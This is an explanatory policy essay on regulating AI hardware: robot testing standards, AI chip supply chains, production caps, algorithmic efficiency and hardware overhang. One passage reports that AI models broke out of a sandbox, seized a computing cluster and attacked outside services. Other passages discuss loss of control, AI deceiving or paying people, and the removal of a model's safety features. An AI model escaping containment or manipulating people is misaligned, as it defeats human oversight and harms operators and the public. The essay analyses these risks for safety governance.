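# Regulating robot components and restricting the production of AI hardware as a safety measure

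## What the controls would cover: robots, AI chips and their makers

Hardware controls on artificial intelligence are rules about the physical things AI depends on, chiefly the robots it operates and the chips it runs on. Most AI regulation, existing or proposed, concerns software and its developers. Hardware controls rely on inspectors being able to find and count chips and robots, which are physical objects made in factories. An AI model is harder to track because it is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

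The full proposal has three parts, and a government could adopt any of them without the others. The first is strict testing, under which no AI unit could go on sale until it had passed a set of safety tests. An "AI unit" is a robot or other machine sold with an AI system in it and treated as one product. The second is heavy regulation of the firms that make the components (motors, sensors, memory, chips), which would need licences and would have to admit inspectors. The third, which goes furthest, is a limit on production. Factories could make the most dangerous components only in approved numbers or to fill approved orders. This would apply above all to AI chips, the processors built for the arithmetic of AI models.

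The last arrangement is sometimes called "contracted production", usually without a definition. Here the term means making a component only to fill an order that a public authority has approved. A production cap is a separate tool that sets a legal limit on how many units anyone may make in a given period.

These measures address three different dangers. The first is ordinary accidents, such as when a robot misjudges a distance and crushes somebody's hand. The second is hijacking or sabotage, in which someone exploits a component, perhaps through a hidden function in a controller or a fake software update, to turn a working machine against its owner or switch off a whole fleet. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not choose, and they can no longer correct it or shut it down.

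Testing before sale works well for preventing accidents. It does much less against a saboteur, who can send clean units to the test laboratory and altered ones to customers. Inspecting the makers of parts is aimed at sabotage, which is also the main worry behind rules already in force, such as the American restrictions on foreign robots. Neither measure does much about an AI that has escaped control, because it could do a great deal of damage through computers alone. It would still need chips to run on, which is the argument for limiting production and the reason debates about production limits are mostly about chips and hardly at all about motors.

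### Inside a humanoid robot

"Robot" is an awkward term to use in regulation. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the definition from the industry's international association, which describes a robot as a powered mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that moves within its environment with a degree of autonomy to perform intended tasks. The association expressly excludes drones, autonomous cars and voice assistants. A testing law using that definition would not cover some of the machines in which an AI system could most easily hurt someone, which is a reason to base the law on AI units instead.

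Whatever its shape, a robot has five hardware systems in VerWey's scheme: a structure, actuators (the motors and gearboxes that produce movement), a power supply, computers and sensors. A humanoid has far more of nearly everything than the robot arm on a car assembly line. VerWey gives these typical figures, with wheeled warehouse robots for comparison:

| | Humanoid robot | Industrial arm | Wheeled mobile robot |
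|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Light full-body frame that can move in about 20–30 independent ways | Heavy fixed base, 4–7 rigid segments | Wheeled platform |
| Actuators | 20–30 or more electric motors, custom gearboxes | 6–7 high-precision motors | 2–4 drive motors |
| Power | Battery, 2–4 kWh | Fixed supply, usually no battery | Battery, 1–3 kWh |
| Computers | One or more fast computers with an AI processor, plus small controllers for the joints | Industrial controller and a safety controller | Navigation computer |
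| Sensors | 2–4 depth cameras; force, balance and touch sensors; microphones | Position sensors at the joints, little that faces outward | Laser ranging, cameras, proximity sensors |
| Cost | About $50,000–500,000 | $20,000–150,000 | $15,000–80,000 |

The price ranges overlap, so a regulator cannot identify the kind of machine from its cost alone. The rows for computers and sensors are more useful. An industrial arm repeats programmed movements and perceives little of its surroundings, so a tester can work through a known list of tasks. A humanoid's software has to choose the next movement from camera images, in places its maker never saw, and it currently does this rather badly. According to VerWey, humanoids in 2026 can finish a half marathon but struggle to navigate a street on their own, and robots in general still do best at the single task they were designed for.

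Humanoids also probably account for under 1% of robotics revenue. Amazon reports operating a million robots, and none of the types VerWey lists at Amazon is a humanoid. A testing regime written with humanoids in mind would mostly end up testing robot arms and warehouse vehicles.

VerWey's list omits the network link, though it includes mobile robots with an interface to fleet-management software, which implies some kind of connection. The link may matter more for sabotage than anything in the table, since a person with access to it could reach many units at once without touching them.

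Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan holds 80% of the market for the precision gears it makes, and German companies are strong in grippers. Many robot makers can buy their other parts from a catalogue, including batteries from CATL in China, cameras from Sony and microcontrollers from NXP in the Netherlands. Nearly all of these suppliers also sell to other industries, such as cars and aerospace, because robots are rarely a large enough market to support a product line. A rule on robot motors would therefore tend to affect motors for other uses too. There is also no standard parts list on which a regulator could base such a rule. Partly for that reason, CSET's *RFI Response*, an earlier filing to the US Commerce Department, calls it nearly impossible even to estimate demand for robot components. The exceptions are a few parts that nobody can yet mass-produce, which financial analysts cited by VerWey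 narrow down to certain torque and touch sensors and a type of precision screw used in actuators.

### Training and inference

The computer inside a robot runs an AI model but usually does not train one. Training a model requires very different hardware from running it.

Training is the computation that creates or changes a model. A model consists largely of numbers, often billions of them. During training, a program runs through enormous quantities of examples and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve the outputs. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, turning an input such as a question or a camera image into an answer or a movement without changing the numbers. Each inference takes little computation compared with a training run, but a popular model performs a vast number of them.

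VerWey describes robot developers as using three computers. A cluster of thousands of AI chips in a data centre trains the model. A small energy-saving processor on the robot, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, runs inference. Another cluster simulates the physical world so that the model can practise there before it handles real objects.

Confiscating every humanoid robot in the world would leave the training clusters running. If the supply of data-centre chips stopped, existing robots could still use the models they already have. New robots might not be affected much either, since VerWey judges that off-the-shelf electronics give most current robots more than enough computing power. Training and inference are harder to separate within data centres. Nvidia sells its data-centre platform for both, and whether a chip can be good at one and useless for the other is a hard technical question.

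### From design to server

An AI chip passes through many hands, but at several steps there are only one or two pairs of them.

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia leads the design business, followed by AMD and by Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy study by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). Google and Amazon also have their own AI chips. The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Samsung is the other manufacturer often mentioned. Fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Each machine costs more than $150 million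 and takes 18 months to build, according to an undated overview by MacroPolo.

The processor needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory chips, and three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the memory to the processor. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the two sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Finally, server makers such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and Supermicro build the packaged chips into racks, along with thousands of cheaper parts. Carpinelli and colleagues find this last stage much harder to trace than the others.

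In Epoch AI's model, the processor leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and leaves packaging about 8 weeks before. An authority that wanted to prevent a chip from being made, rather than block its delivery, would have to act before the processor leaves the fab.

The share of production that goes to AI varies greatly between steps. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. The rest of the advanced wafers became chips for phones, personal computers and network equipment. Epoch AI inferred these figures from company revenues and assumed prices, since nobody publishes the counts. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower packaging share, 80–85%, after TSMC expanded its capacity. Under either estimate,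 a limit on HBM or advanced packaging would fall mostly on AI, whereas a limit on advanced wafers would also hit the phone industry unless inspectors could tell which wafers were for AI.

Supply shortages already limit AI chip production. Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory took its place. Epoch AI describes all three HBM makers as effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Spending by the four designers on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. A legal cap would have to withstand this financial pressure to expand production. Barriers to entry would help somewhat. Carpinelli and colleagues call the industry's main segments oligopolies and note that a leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and requires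 know-how that is hard to copy, so a newcomer could not quickly replace a capped producer's lost output.

### Private orders and a public veto

"Contracted production" mostly describes how the industry already works. Nvidia owns no fabs and orders its processors from foundries, which are fabs that make chips for hire. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as sources of its memory; and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron for assembly and testing. Nvidia calls this a "fabless and contracting manufacturing strategy", and in periods of growth it may place orders it cannot cancel, or pay deposits, to secure capacity. TSMC makes only what its customers have designed, and its *Company Profile* reports 534 customers and 12,682 products for 2025.

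Under the new controls, the designer or the foundry would have to submit the chip order to a public authority before the foundry started any wafers. The authority could approve, reduce or refuse the order. Because the fab would need a licence, the authority would have leverage over a foundry that went ahead without approval.

Governments can already block a chip at a later point, when it crosses a border. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence to keep selling its H20 chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, according to the *2026 Annual Report*. Rules of this kind serve national security and restrict where a chip may go, but not whether it may be made. Refusing a chip at the order stage, before the wafers and memory are bought, should leave less unsold stock, though the designer would still have paid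 for the design.

Checking chips when they are ordered also works better for those that never go on sale. According to Epoch AI, Google and Amazon make AI chips mainly for their own data centres. A test required before sale could miss these chips entirely, but the authority would still see any order placed with an outside foundry. Intel and Samsung design processors and have their own fabs, so a rule that covered only outside orders would miss the chips they make for themselves. The rule would have to count internal orders as well.

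## Deciding whether limits on hardware would reduce the danger

An authority that refused chip orders would raise the price of computing for hospitals and universities as well as for AI companies, and it would hold back useful AI along with dangerous AI. These harms would be justified only if an AI with fewer chips to run on, or fewer robots to operate, would be less dangerous.

### A chain of claims about chip factories

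An early and unusually explicit case for slowing AI through chip factories comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2012), in *Slowing Moore's Law*. Moore's law is the trend, now many decades old, for chips to deliver more and more computing for the same money. The argument has four links:

1. Some kinds of AI cannot appear until computing is cheap enough.
2. Cheap computing depends on a small number of extremely expensive fabs.
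3. Fabs are too big to hide, so states can control them.
4. States that regulated the fabs could therefore delay those kinds of AI.

The first link in Gwern's 2012 argument was about brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain in enough detail for the copy to think. The estimates he collected of the computing this would take ranged from 10^18 to 10^43 operations a second, which put the date anywhere from 2019 to 2111. He expected AI designed from scratch to depend more on clever software, so slower hardware would have made designed AI more likely to arrive first. This makes the argument harder to apply now, because OpenAI and its competitors are building designed AI.

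The link between hardware and danger still holds because designed AI also turned out to need enormous amounts of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs is growing about 5x a year. There are exceptions, such as AlphaFold 2, a program with superhuman skill at predicting the shapes of proteins, which took about a hundredth of the training computation of GPT-4 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A limit on chips would do little about a dangerous specialised model that needed so little computation.

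The second link has grown stronger. Gwern cites a count of 20 manufacturers for an old generation of chips and only 5 for the newest, and today TSMC alone makes most advanced chips. He argues that even if regulation scattered the industry into smaller fabs that regulators could not track, progress would still slow, because fabs have steep economies of scale and smaller ones would make more expensive chips.

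A rule that froze chip technology but let factories make as many chips as they liked would miss most of the growth in the computation used to train AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) takes Moore's law to be worth about 32x over ten years, or 1.4x a year. Training computation has been growing at 5x a year, so most of the growth must come from other sources, such as buying more chips, designing them specially for AI and running them for longer. A production cap is aimed at this larger part of the growth.

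Fabs are hard to hide. *Slowing Moore's Law* describes one that draws 55–65 megawatts and another with 400,000 square feet of clean rooms. Illegal drug laboratories survive because their processes are small and fairly simple, unlike a fab's. A secret fab for the finest patterns would also need EUV machines from ASML, which presumably knows who buys them. But states might not agree to act together, and Gwern thought China's participation a remote possibility. He was writing about regulation rather than violence. He argues at length that terrorism would fail, and he predicts that no state will ever attack a fab to delay AI.

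Gwern supports the last step of his argument, that interfering with factories delays progress, with evidence from accidents. In December 2010 a voltage dip of about 0.07 seconds stopped a Toshiba memory fab, which took two days to return to full operation and lost 20% of its output for the quarter. In October 2011 floods in Thailand hit an area with a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. Gwern estimates that the floods delayed the fall in hard-drive prices by two years. The storage company Backblaze's cost per gigabyte did not return to its pre-flood level until September 2013, and prices then fell more slowly than even Gwern had predicted.

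This is suggestive, but hard drives are a different product, and their makers were merging into three companies at the same time, which gave the remaining companies less reason to cut prices. The evidence from a 1993 fire is more ambiguous. The fire destroyed a plant that made most of the world's supply of a resin used in memory chips, and memory prices on the open market more than doubled in about four weeks. Yet the industry identified plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week. Accidents also differ from laws because everyone expects the disruption to end, so companies start rebuilding at once. A lasting legal limit would probably delay progress longer than a flood, if it held. Berglas, who had proposed a moratorium on faster computers before Gwern wrote, later gave up the idea because he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

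### Why hardware is easier to govern than software

Gwern's argument is about chip factories, while Sastry and colleagues also consider the data centres where the chips are used. They name four properties that make computing hardware easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

Large amounts of hardware can be detected. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and most buildings that house such clusters are visible in satellite images. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal which models run in it.

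Hardware is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip busy with one job is unavailable for another, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Computing power can also be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. Finally, the supply of chips is concentrated and slow to expand.

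All four properties affect whether a state could enforce a limit, but whether the limit would make anybody safer depends on timing. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together. Once the model is finished, people can copy it, steal it and run it on relatively few chips, so regulators have little hope of finding every copy. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of finished models would not be adequate against the most severe risks, and that regulators must also control development. They cite the example of Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had published. Researchers removed its safety features with $200 and a single graphics processor, so a production cap would come much too late for a model like that.

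Sastry and colleagues also argue that rules on AI chips can leave ordinary computing alone. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. This argument has probably weakened since then. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 12% of advanced processor production, a share large enough that changes in AI chip production would affect phone makers. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the 2022 estimates are shares of the number of chips.

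Sastry and colleagues discuss an annual production quota as one option but do not recommend it. They consider it an open question whether anyone should trust policymakers to set the pace of an entire technical field.

### Robots and an AI's need for people

Limits on robot parts need their own justification, since they would leave the data centres running. The usual argument is that an AI with no machines under its control cannot carry or repair anything, or physically stop a technician from pulling out a cable.

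An AI also depends on people to keep its hardware running. People operate the power stations, replace failed equipment and staff the fabs. Gwern gives figures of more than 38,000 employees for TSMC and more than 104,000 for Intel. An AI that killed or drove away those workers would soon lose its electricity and its supply of new chips. This gives humanity a kind of protection even against an AI that it has failed to control. Large numbers of capable robots would remove that protection because they could do the work instead.

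Today's robots are nowhere near able to keep a fab going. That is a good deal harder than navigating a street, which the humanoids VerWey describes already struggle to do alone. A limit on robots would therefore preserve a dependence on human workers that isn't about to end. This could be a reason to set the limit early, before warehouses and factories come to rely on millions of humanoids and their owners start to lobby, or equally a reason to focus on chips first.

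A more serious difficulty is that an AI can do a great deal of harm without a body. In July 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain them. They took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents. IFP's account of the July attack involves no robots, and a ban on humanoids would have made no difference to it. A cap on chip production adopted a month earlier would not have helped either, because the models were running on chips that already existed.

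An AI can also act through people, by paying, persuading or deceiving them. Sastry and colleagues point out that if a model designed a new pathogen, the design could spread widely. Anyone with a suitable laboratory could then make the pathogen. But human helpers may refuse, or get suspicious and call the police, and a plan that needs thousands of them is hard to keep secret. A fleet of robots under one controller has none of these weaknesses, so this part of the argument for limiting robots holds despite the Hugging Face example. Limits on robots could help keep an AI dependent on people, but they could not stop it from misusing those people or attacking computers.

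### Better algorithms on the same chips

The standard objection to chip limits is that AI can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If training methods become three times as efficient, the same chips can do work that previously required three times as many.

The computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls each year, but the rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reduction of 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study. For language models between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated 2.83x a year, and a later reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gives about 2.1x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models with later ones that matched them using less computation. The reductions range from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x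 a year, but the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

Small differences in the yearly rate of efficiency improvement compound into large ones. Some proposals would stop the production of training-capable chips for ten years. If the stock of hardware stayed frozen for that long and efficiency improved by a factor g each year, the same chips could do the work of g^10 times as many chips today. The last column below shows how many chips a training run that needs 100,000 today would need after ten years, if it took the same length of time.

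| Yearly gain | Basis for the rate | Gain after ten years | Chips needed instead of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Assumption: a shortage of chips slows research | 58x | About 1,700 |
| 2.1x | Gundlach and colleagues | About 1,700x | About 60 |
| 3x | Slightly above Ho and colleagues' 2.83x | About 59,000x | 2 |
| 6x | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | About 60 million x | Less than 1 |

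If the number of chips needed for a run falls 3x a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips will take about two after ten years. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips in it, but they will not find two chips in a cupboard. At 1.5x a year, the same run will still take about 1,700 chips, which need a sizeable space and power supply. The 1.5x rate is a guess at how far a chip shortage might slow research, and nobody has measured it.

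Even if algorithms kept improving at 3x a year, freezing hardware would slow progress, because the hardware would otherwise have grown as well. Without the freeze, training computation growing at 5x a year and algorithms improving at 3x a year would together give a gain of 15x a year. At that pace, it takes about four years to reach the 59,000x gain that algorithms alone would bring in ten, so a decade under the freeze would bring roughly four years' worth of progress. If the freeze also slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.5x a year, the decade would bring about a year and a half's worth. These estimates somewhat overstate the limit's effect. They assume that the 5x trend would otherwise have lasted the full decade, which means training runs nearly 10 million times larger than today's, and money or electricity might well have run out first. They also assume that the largest training run stops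 growing when the stock of chips does, but a developer could give a bigger share of its chips to one run or run them for longer.

Sastry and colleagues also reply that the computation needed for any given level of ability falls while the computation needed to be at the frontier rises. As long as more chips still produce better models, the most capable ones will come from a few large companies that a state can regulate. Regulating them helps if the danger comes from whichever model is best at the time, but much less if models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, since smaller and smaller groups would be able to reach it. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the large, governable clusters to develop defences, for instance in cybersecurity, before that happens.

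#### Why a shortage of chips might slow research

The lower rate in the table is plausible because algorithmic research itself uses chips. Researchers have to train models to test a new training method, and under a freeze those experiments would compete with paying customers for a fixed supply of computing.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of different designs, with up to 29 million adjustable numbers each, and measured how much computation each design needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than 2x. Combined, these improvements gave a 7.9x reduction relative to an older design called the LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7x. The big exception was the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew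 with the size of the training run, from 7.9x at one level of performance to 29x at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gave an advantage of 352x for an early version of the Transformer.

Two changes that help more at larger scale, the Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data, account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, counted on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms may therefore be a side effect of ever larger training runs. If the runs stopped growing, the advantage of methods already in use would stop growing too. Better new methods would also be harder to recognise, because a design that works best at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues list regulatory restrictions among the limits on computing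 that may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea of a single yearly rate. For example, when a series of ever larger Transformers all use the same refinement, worth a constant 2x over the plain version, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year measured against the LSTM but doesn't grow at all measured against the plain Transformer. A rate taken from an old baseline is a poor guide to what researchers will find in the next ten years, which is a reason to distrust the largest numbers in the table.

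This gives regulators only limited reassurance. The experiments used tiny models, and the 352x figure comes from extending their trend to training runs many thousands of times larger. The study also stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, which one estimate counts as a 10x gain. A freeze on production would leave today's clusters in place, so researchers could keep testing ideas at a scale far beyond anything available when the Transformer appeared. If they found another idea as good as the Transformer, they would immediately get its full advantage at that scale.

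AI systems are also starting to do some of the research. IFP reports conflicting evidence on whether this is speeding up progress. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that its recent models have moved onto a faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Under a freeze, automated researchers might choose better experiments and so learn more from each one. But they also run on AI chips, which leaves fewer chips for the experiments.

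### Hardware overhang

The other main objection is that a limit could increase the danger when it ends. Computing power left unused during the limit, called a hardware overhang, could allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards. Suppose a treaty banned large training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, and the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year. When the treaty lapsed, developers would have 32 times as many chips as when it began, and five years of untested ideas for using them. They could go straight to a model far more capable than any before it, skipping the intermediate models in which someone might have noticed a problem.

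The overhang consists of computing power that the ban kept out of training, even if it was used for something else. Companies would probably spend the five years using their data-centre chips for inference, and they could often switch the same chips to training when the ban ended.

The risk is therefore greatest when a rule limits the use of chips but not their production. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a rule on use, with hard caps on the computation used to train and operate AI systems, enforced partly by security features in the chips. Such caps have the great advantage of applying immediately to existing hardware. But unless they also reduced demand for chips, the stock would keep growing, and so would the consequences of a repeal or successful evasion.

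A limit on production leaves little computing power unused, because developers can use every chip they have, and the stock shrinks slowly as chips wear out. When the limit ends, new chips arrive only as fast as factories can make them. The first extra chips would take at least about four months, the time needed for packaging and later steps, and a large increase would take much longer. Sastry and colleagues observe that if fabs were already working at capacity, lifting a quota might yield no additional chips for several years, because new fabs take years to build. They list this delay as a drawback of quotas, since a society that changed its mind could not get chips quickly, but it is what makes quotas attractive to someone worried about overhang.

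One proposed alternative to a quota is a government "compute reserve" that would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at whatever pace seemed safe. Chipmakers would keep their revenue and their reason to build fabs. But the reserve could easily bring back the overhang, because its stockpile would make a sudden jump possible if a new government quickly released the chips.

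Production limits don't remove the problem entirely. Algorithms and chip designs would keep improving during the limit, even if nobody could build the new chips. If regulators capped AI chips but not other advanced chips, fabs could make phone processors in the meantime and return to AI chips fairly soon after the cap ended. The speed of the recovery would then depend mostly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, whose production lines serve AI almost exclusively. A cap would slow the recovery if it stopped companies from building more of these lines. If companies built them anyway in anticipation of the cap ending, the unused capacity would sit in factories instead of data centres.

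## Testing robots and other AI units before they are sold

Limits on chip production would be new law almost everywhere, but testing machines before sale is an old practice. Laboratories already know how to test a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. Their methods are poorly suited to a machine that walks around and uses a learned model to choose its movements.

A complete test has seven stages. The maker defines what the unit is for, lists the hazards, tests the parts, tests the whole machine and has an outside body check the results. After the sale, someone monitors the units in service and retests them when the software changes.

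### The intended use and the hazards

A robot's intended use determines which rules apply to it. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide for European buyers, notes that the same humanoid can fall under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot. A buyer therefore has to decide where the robot will work, what it will do and who will be near it before talking to a manufacturer.

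The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) wrote the current edition for workplaces that exclude the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. ISO 13482 covers service robots, including those for personal use. General-purpose humanoids are hard to test before sale because they appeal to buyers as machines that might do almost any task almost anywhere, and testers cannot list every hazard that would involve. An authority could approve a humanoid only for named tasks and places, and require software that blocks all other uses. That would make the robot less useful, and some owners would look for ways around the restrictions.

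The maker then lists what could go wrong. ISO 10218 lists significant hazards and sets requirements for power loss, faulty components and unexpected start-up. The maker's list should also include foreseeable misuse, as an early robot death shows. In 1981 a robot at a Kawasaki plant in Japan killed a worker, Kenji Urada. *On Robots Killing People*, a Schneier on Security essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer that favours stricter regulation, repeats a claim that the robot had worked out that pushing him into another machine was the best way to remove a threat. Readers disputed this. One quoted a newspaper report in which factory officials said that unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada had apparently jumped over it and then brushed against the on-switch. If the officials were right, the factory had not planned for someone climbing over the fence.

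### Parts and whole machines

Engineers have good methods for testing the parts that keep a machine safe, such as emergency stops and speed limiters. ISO 13849-1, a standard for control systems, grades these parts by how rarely they fail dangerously. Mantis Robotics (2026), an American company, announced that the testing firm SGS Fimko had certified its MR-1 arm, which works at high speed without a fence, and that all the arm's safety features had reached "performance level d". At that level, a safety function should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Engineers don't run an arm for that long to check the rate. They mostly calculate it from failure records for switches and circuits, and from how the design copes when one of them breaks.

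No such records exist for a learned model that mistakes a child for a coat on a hook. The electronics running the model can work perfectly while its output is wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing test methods for robots that use AI, and its *Embodied AI and Data Generation for Robotics* notes that evaluating the risks of an AI system has little overlap with existing automation practice. Even this project is mainly about productivity, since it is meant to help manufacturers adopt AI.

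Safe parts can also be combined into an unsafe machine. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 describes how to measure a robot's stopping time and distance and, for one class of robots, the maximum force an arm can exert. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only a complete application can be validated as safe for working alongside people. For example, an arm that can bump people harmlessly with an empty gripper can wound them if the gripper holds a knife. ISO therefore treats the robot as partly completed machinery and covers the finished installation in the standard's second part. A law that required tests only of bare robots would approve unfinished products, which is another reason to test AI units with their tools and software in place.

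An emergency stop that cuts the power makes most factory arms safer, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, names falls after a loss of power as a new hazard.

### Robots that must balance to stand

Until recently, no standard fully covered a humanoid robot walking around a factory. BSI, the British standards body, explained in a proposal that ISO 10218 did not deal with the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 did not deal with industrial sites, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excluded robots that have to balance. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, finds that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without having to balance.

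ISO approved work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. It covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay upright, however many legs or wheels it has, because the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028. She calls that fast, and it is by the standards of the field: the last revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ISO's own descriptions of the four standards give these scopes:

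| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Hazards of moving around; places open to the public | Current edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, personal and commercial | Industrial and medical uses | 2014 edition current; final draft of its replacement in approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Homes and other non-industrial places; robots steered entirely by an operator | Committee draft |
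| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Some applications | Working draft |

ISO's new standard for balancing robots covers only workplaces that restrict public access, so it will not apply to humanoids sold for home use. Those would come under ISO's revised standard for service robots. Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that neither standard had been published.

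Over 140 Chinese manufacturers released more than 330 humanoid robot models in 2025, according to Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов*. China presented a national system of standards for them, with a part on safety and ethics, only in 2026. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most were about physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards. An authority that wanted to test humanoids today would have to write much of the test itself.

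### Who checks the maker's results

A maker that tests its own robot has an interest in passing it. ISO standards are not law, although Franklin notes that companies have to follow them once customers or regulators demand certificates. Peggy Johnson, who runs the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has asked American policymakers to favor voluntary, industry-led standards over binding rules. Schneier and Ottenheimer reply with the history of steam boilers, whose makers also claimed that the technology was too complex to regulate quickly. Rules came only after a boiler disaster at a shoe factory in 1905. Voluntary certification works well for makers that want the certificate, but those are probably not the makers a regulator most needs to stop.

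The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It still lets most makers assess their own machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need a third-party assessment. Most are conventional equipment, such as vehicle servicing lifts and guards for removable drive shafts, but the list also includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

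EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the assessment procedures in the regulation's annexes. In a type-examination, an outside body examines a specimen and the maker declares that the rest of production matches it. Under full quality assurance, the body audits the maker's system for design and production. Unit verification means checking every machine. Type-examination is cheap for a mass product, and it would be much harder for a saboteur to cheat if inspectors picked units from a warehouse or bought them anonymously. Approval by the US Federal Communications Commission concerns radio interference and national security, and doesn't show that a robot is safe to stand next to.

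One large gap in the European rule is that it applies only to AI that performs a safety function, such as a vision system that stops a robot when somebody comes close. If a conventional controller did that job, the model that plans the robot's other movements could reach customers without any outside examination.

The other gap comes from the word "self-evolving". If it covers only systems that keep learning after the sale, most makers could avoid the rule by freezing the model before they ship it. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that training counts as evolution, so the rule covers frozen models too. Consultancies earn money from compliance work, but the wider reading makes more sense as safety policy. A frozen model is easier to test because it stays the same, but its maker still cannot tell from the code what it will do in a new situation.

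### The AI Act and the omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets further requirements for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and from August 2027 to AI safety components inside machines and other regulated products. The first deadline would have arrived before the relevant standards were ready, which *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes as widely considered unworkable. In a package called the digital omnibus on AI, the EU postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components inside products (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*).

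The omnibus also moved machinery into a group of products to which few of the AI Act's articles apply directly. The European Parliament had wanted to take all regulated products out of the Act, arguing that it would duplicate the rules they already face. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the remaining provisions mainly cover classification, testing in real conditions and amendments to other laws. The Council of the EU (2026) expects the laws for each sector to take over corresponding requirements in due course. The European Commission must add them to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French body for occupational risks.

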